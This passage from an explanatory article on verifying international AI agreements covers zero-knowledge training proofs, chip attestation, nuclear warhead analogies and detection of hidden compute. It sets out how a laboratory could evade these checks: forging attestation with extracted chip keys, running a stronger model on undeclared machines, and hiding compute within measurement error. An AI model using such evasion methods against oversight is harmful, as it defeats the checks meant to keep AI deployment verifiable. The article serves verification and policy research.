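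But the auditor verifies only the steps it picks. If it picks 1,000 out of a million, it has a one in 1,000 chance of checking a particular step at which the laboratory swapped the weights. The record also does not cover a strong model trained in a different run or before the agreement began.

Much of this is still only a design. Other researchers have proved inference for models with up to 13 billion weights, and have proved a single step of light retraining on a model of that size in about 250 seconds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed the training of a seven-billion-weight model on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. From that and other measurements, they estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. They think a working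 demonstration is possible within about 36 months.

They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the part of a training step that computes how each weight should change. They write that nobody has demonstrated this in zero knowledge for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean in the arithmetic that AI chips use, since earlier systems did prove such steps in simplified arithmetic. The design also does not yet cover training spread over several data centres, models that use only some of their weights for each word, or the reinforcement learning that usually follows pre-training. For most current models, the chain would therefore stop before the finished model.

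### Chips that report which weights they hold

A trusted execution environment that signs a hash of the weights it loads could link the tested model to the one in use with much less effort, provided both states trust the chip. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of its earlier verification work suggests that a verifier could require the code and weights used in evaluation to be verifiably the same as those used in training or deployment. This could expose an owner that substitutes a weaker model for the test.

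In the example, the chip that runs the June evaluation would report the hash of $M_{30}$. At random times in July, the evaluator could then request reports from the chips that serve users. A chip running $M_{80}$ would report a different hash. Each request would contain a new random number for the chip to sign, so the laboratory could not reuse an old report.

The reports have to cover everything a chip runs, because a chip with an accurate report of $M_{30}$ might also have $M_{80}$ in memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a design that relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would sign a record of every piece of work, and the laboratory could not skip or delete a record.

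Cankaya describes a separate test for whether a second model is in memory. The evaluator fills all free memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. A laboratory that had overwritten some of the data with $M_{80}$ would have to fetch the missing pieces from another machine. Local memory responds in roughly 0.1 microseconds and a neighbouring server in one or two, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish the two response times.

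There are serious doubts about whether the chips can withstand an attack by a state. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough, and that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key. With that key, the laboratory could sign a report for $M_{30}$ while the chip ran $M_{80}$. Earlier security hardware has also been vulnerable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars.

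Rival states also have to worry about the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves no added parts for an inspector to find. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The sealed room therefore has a separate computer for each side.

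### Where the reference warhead comes from

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with physical objects. The disarmament proof by Glaser, Barak and Goldston compares a test item with a reference item that both sides accept as a real warhead. Slides by Glaser (2015) show the procedure.

1. The host state secretly loads two arrays of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference item's image.
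2. The inspector decides at random which array to use on which item.
3. Neutrons pass through both items into the arrays. If an item matches the negative, every detector ends up with about the same count, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

A host with a fake test item could prepare one array to match the fake, but half the time the inspector would use that array on the reference item and see the mismatch. After five rounds the chance of detection is above 95 per cent. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston calculated that the method could also expose a host that had removed material from the test item.

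A match shows only that the two items are alike, so a host could pass every round with two identical dummies. A Sandia Lab News article on a related method notes that the two sides would still have to agree on an authentic "golden" warhead to compare others with. The laboratory's plan resembles the pair of dummies because $M_{30}$ is both the declared model and the tested one.

Inspectors could avoid using a reference by checking general attributes, much as an input predicate checks a model. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this has been the preferred approach partly because it can keep classified items out of the inspection. But it leaves some ways of cheating undetected, and they argue that deeper cuts in arsenals would call for comparison with a reference.

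An inspector can obtain a genuine reference by choosing a weapon at random from those on deployed missiles. A state relies on those missiles for its defence, so it has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them. If it put dummies on 10 per cent of its missiles, it would disarm a tenth of its force for only a 10 per cent chance that the inspector would pick a dummy as the reference.

An evaluator could choose its reference model in the same way instead of accepting the January declaration. It could pick a random server at a random time, have the sealed computers hash the weights in use there, and require the laboratory to enter those weights in the June test. The laboratory would then need to run $M_{30}$ for most of its real work to have a good chance of passing, which would seriously harm its business if its customers expect $M_{80}$.

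The comparison fails because a model is easy to copy. A state that moves its real warheads off its missiles can no longer launch them, but a laboratory can leave $M_{30}$ on every server the evaluator might pick and still run $M_{80}$ somewhere else.

### A strong model on undeclared machines

Suppose the laboratory serves the public with $M_{30}$ from its declared data centre, and serves its own government with $M_{80}$ from a building the evaluator doesn't know about. $M_{30}$ had its own complete training run, so the proof of training is valid. It also produced the public answers, so every recomputed answer matches and the proofs of inference are valid. The chips correctly report $M_{30}$, a reference model taken from a random server is also $M_{30}$, and the June test returns "below".

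The impossibility proof shows that adding more checks of this kind does not help, because the evaluator would observe the same things on the declared machines if the laboratory were honest and owned only $M_{30}$. The evaluator needs evidence about machines that the laboratory has not declared.

It is more likely to detect the training of a strong model than its use. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, whereas a seven-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes and can run on a single data-centre chip. Running a leading model for a few officials takes more than that, but still only a small fraction of the chips that trained it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore covers only large-scale computing and acknowledges that small deployments could escape some of its methods. If the laboratory trained $M_{80}$ before the agreement began, there may be no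 training left to detect.

The laboratory might also hide the training inside its declared data centre. An inspector could measure the electricity the chips use and compare it with what the declared work should need, but such estimates have a margin of error. On a site with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error could hide unreported work on 5,000 chips, which is enough to count as large-scale. Network taps between the servers could narrow the margin, but full coverage would require engineers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

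*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes finding hidden clusters by tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction and inspecting a random sample to confirm their location and owner. This would work best for new chips, since inspectors would have to track down millions of existing ones. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working without regular approval from the verifier. That would make a hidden cluster useless, but it would also let the verifier switch off a rival's computers, so the states might require several parties to approve any shutdown.

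The remaining methods depend on people. Inspectors can interview staff and protect whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other state's cooperation. Developing a leading model has typically involved hundreds of people. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret, the probability of a leak would be $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 per cent. With ten people, it would be under 10 per cent. A state would also choose those ten for their loyalty, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

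A laboratory that intends to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats an inspection system as roughly as strong as its weakest part. Suppose sampled answers would expose a substitution on declared machines 95 per cent of the time, but the evaluator would find a hidden cluster only 20 per cent of the time. The laboratory would use a hidden cluster, and raising the number of sampled answers from 300 to 3,000 would leave its chance of getting caught at 20 per cent.
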